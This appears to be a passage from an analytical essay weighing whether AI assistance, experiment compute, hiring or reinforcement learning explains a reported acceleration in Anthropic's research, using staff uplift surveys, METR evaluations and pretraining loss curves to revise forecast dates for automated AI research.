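Anthropic's staff reported a 12-fold uplift in October. Tadepalli had used a lower figure of 7 in his explainer, which in Greenblatt's model means AI speeds up overall progress by a factor of about 1.6. He now considers even 7 implausible. He calculates that if AI made every researcher seven times as fast, Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers, or 91% of its experiment compute, than give up frontier AI.

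The 98% figure is so high because extra researchers partly duplicate each other's work. Tadepalli's numbers fit a rule in which making everyone seven times as fast is worth as much as having 7² = 49 times as many people. A company that kept only one researcher in fifty, each working seven times as fast, would then get about as much done as before. He suspects that few people at Anthropic would accept that trade.

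OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question. By his account, the median researcher would give up 40% of the team's headcount, or 30% of its compute, to use frontier AI instead of GPT-5.2. Under the same rule, giving up 40% of the team corresponds to a speed-up of 1 ÷ √0.6 ≈ 1.3, and his calculation for compute gives about the same. A speed-up of 1.3 would make overall progress only 1.10 to 1.12 times as fast. He expects the true figure to be higher, but not by much.

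The survey is better evidence than emoji votes on Slack because it asks people what they would trade, not how many times faster they feel. Tadepalli suspects that someone who says she is 12 times as productive would never say she is 1,100% more productive. He wrote his review of METR's report in eight hours and thinks it would have taken a full working week without AI. That is a fivefold speed-up, but only for those eight hours.

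However, the question compares frontier AI with GPT-5.2, not with having no AI. If GPT-5.2 already made researchers 1.5 times as fast, a further factor of 1.3 would bring the total to almost 2. The comparison is fairer as an explanation of Anthropic's recent acceleration, because GPT-5.2 came out in December 2025, two months after progress sped up, according to METR. The respondents also worked at a different company, and few people have practice estimating how many colleagues they would trade for an AI model.

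Together, Tadepalli's arguments about compute and labour don't fully explain a doubling of the pace. Doubling experiment compute relative to trend speeds progress up by a factor of 1.24, and labour adds a factor of 1.12 at most, which multiply to about 1.4. METR would not have been surprised by a speed-up that small, so he could be right if the true figure is near the bottom of METR's range. If the pace did double, experiment compute must have grown much more than in his example, AI must have helped much more than the OpenAI survey implies, or something else contributed.

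### Hiring, reinforcement learning and a redacted factor

Several people have suggested other explanations. dprkay guesses that the number of researchers working on capabilities grows 1.5- to 2-fold a year, and notes that two of the 11 researchers quoted by METR mentioned hiring as a major factor. Anthropic replaced another researcher's preferred explanation with "redacted non-AI factor", so readers can't tell whether it was experiment compute.

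A comment posted after METR's report came out, in the LessWrong thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), gives a different explanation. OpenAI's scores on the public ECI began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models trained with large-scale reinforcement learning. Anthropic's scores show a similar change only in late 2025, so it could be the same one-time speed-up a year later. OpenAI's scores rose at a roughly constant rate after the speed-up, and on this account Anthropic's would do the same.

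Figures that Kaplan later published are some evidence against this. Three versions of Claude Sonnet from June 2024 to February 2025 had almost the same result after the first stage of training, but their AECI scores rose from 130 to 140.5. Reinforcement learning was therefore already substantially improving Anthropic's models well before October 2025, though the company may still have greatly expanded its use of reinforcement learning later.

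### Google DeepMind's return

Like many others, Tadepalli had stopped counting Google DeepMind as a leading lab. He had assumed stronger internal models would keep OpenAI and Anthropic ahead. Then Google released Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Neon, which did very well on benchmarks. He asks how DeepMind could have caught up with weaker internal models if AI's help were now decisive. He also thinks DeepMind's results on automating research look more like OpenAI's than like METR's description of Anthropic.

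A lab can catch up by learning which methods work at other labs or by using more chips, so this is weak evidence about how much AI helped Anthropic. It is better evidence that rivals can still catch up with the leaders. Tadepalli concedes that a gap between internal models probably remains. The figures reported by 机器之心 suggest the gap could be large. Anthropic's best internal model scored 186.3 on the AECI in November, 6.9 points above Claude Fable 5.2, its strongest public model. At the pace METR measured, that is almost three months of progress. DeepMind's best internal model may be equally far ahead of its public ones.

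Lastly, he argues that people's updates are "suspiciously asymmetric". Some people wrote that METR's report had made them feel physically ill. Forecasters who react this strongly to alarming news should react just as strongly to reassuring news, such as the OpenAI survey. The criticism applies less to the AI Futures Project, which moved its dates later several times in 2025.

### Which of the 2027 dates are affected

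METR's strongest counterargument is that it still thought AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration after seeing Anthropic's records of training compute and headcount and interviewing the company's staff. But METR couldn't publish most of its evidence, so outsiders can't check how it treated experiment compute.

If Tadepalli is right that experiment compute mattered as much as AI, AI's contribution to Anthropic's pace was about 1.4, not the 1.7 that the AI Futures Project used. The filtered model, which gave February 2027 for SAR, would then select slower simulations and give a later date. The straight-line extrapolation of research taste is less sensitive to this change because it extends the recent pace regardless of its cause. However, it assumes that Anthropic can keep adding compute as fast as it has been.

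The mid-2028 date, which is based on labour uplift, depends on the staff reports Tadepalli distrusts. If the true uplift in October was 3 rather than 12, the part above 1 was 2 rather than 11, and it needs another two and a half doublings to reach 11. At 3.5 months per doubling, that moves the date to early 2029. The late-2027 estimate, which is based on Anthropic's automation levels, does not depend on the staff reports or on the cause of the acceleration, so his arguments about compute and labour don't change it.

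None of the group's methods for dating SAR addresses his point about the step to TED-AI. The group has modelled that step, but METR's report doesn't test the assumption that AI research alone is enough.

### METR's update on public models

On 20 November, two days before Tadepalli's post, Kinniment and colleagues published METR's new evaluations of public models. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities were still improving exponentially, while models remained weaker at judgement than at coding. METR had added more open-ended tasks, and tasks that it estimated would take people far longer than the original ones. Timing people on such long tasks is slow and expensive, which is one reason rapid progress is hard to measure.

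Two of the new tasks tested judgement. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The first result matters more here because designing evaluations is part of AI research. It suggests that tasks without clear measures of success could delay SAR as well as TED-AI.

Designs can improve from hopeless to nearly good enough without any of them counting as useful, so a count of zero is weak evidence about how quickly AI is improving at this work. The evaluation also left out the unreleased models that made the acceleration at Anthropic visible. The update therefore supports Tadepalli's caution about judgement, but gives no reason to think that progress on well-specified tasks is slowing.

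Naam finds a similar gap between benchmarks and real work inside the labs. A projection from benchmark scores gave leading models a time horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% reliability on 1 September, 133 times his central estimate of about 12 minutes from OpenAI's data on real work.

### Two curves of pretraining loss

Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's record of pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence* on the day Tadepalli posted his argument. Loss falls as a model assigns a higher probability to each correct next token (a word or part of a word). If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 corresponds to a typical probability of 40%, and GPT-6.2 Astra's loss of 0.761 to 47%.

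Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss on OpenAI's curve fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, sees the data as confirmation that pretraining still brings gains.

AI's help is only one possible cause of the acceleration. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed its problems and applied two years of ordinary human research at once. The curve changes at a model that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described in much the same way. If this is correct, much of the acceleration was catch-up and should fade. OpenAI's ECI scores accelerated much less than its loss did, which is another reason not to read "seven times" as the speed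 of AI progress in general.

Kaplan released Anthropic's curve on 4 December. The loss fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.250 for Mythos Preview in April 2026, and then to 0.225 for an internal model in November. Based on these three values alone, the loss fell about 2.1 times as fast after April as before. If Anthropic's staff were already using Mythos Preview in February, counting from then lowers the factor to 1.5.

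The two companies' loss values can't be compared directly. OpenAI measured loss on its own code, and, as Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word, which lowers the loss per token.

Because loss leaves out reinforcement learning, it can also rank models in the wrong order. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) compares GPT-4o with OpenAI's reasoning model o3, which had about the same loss but scored 149 on capability against GPT-4o's 127. GPT-4.5 had a much lower loss than o3 but scored only 137.

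Kaplan's capability scores provide a better check on METR's estimate. Anthropic's internal models scored 181.8 in September and 186.3 in November, after METR had finished its study. At the old pace, two months would have added about 2.6 points, and at the new one about 4.8. The actual gain was 4.5. Two uncertain scores are weak evidence, but they are consistent with METR's estimate of the pace of progress. They don't answer Tadepalli's question about what caused that pace.

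Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" at a loss between 0.68 and 0.70, though he doesn't know what they will be. OpenAI's best internal model had a loss of 0.732 in November. At the pace since February, OpenAI would reach 0.70 in early February 2027, after about two and a half months. At the earlier pace, it would take almost a year and a half.

Anthropic's loss curve may be harder to interpret in 2027. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks, so the curve could stop falling for a while even if research continued at full speed.
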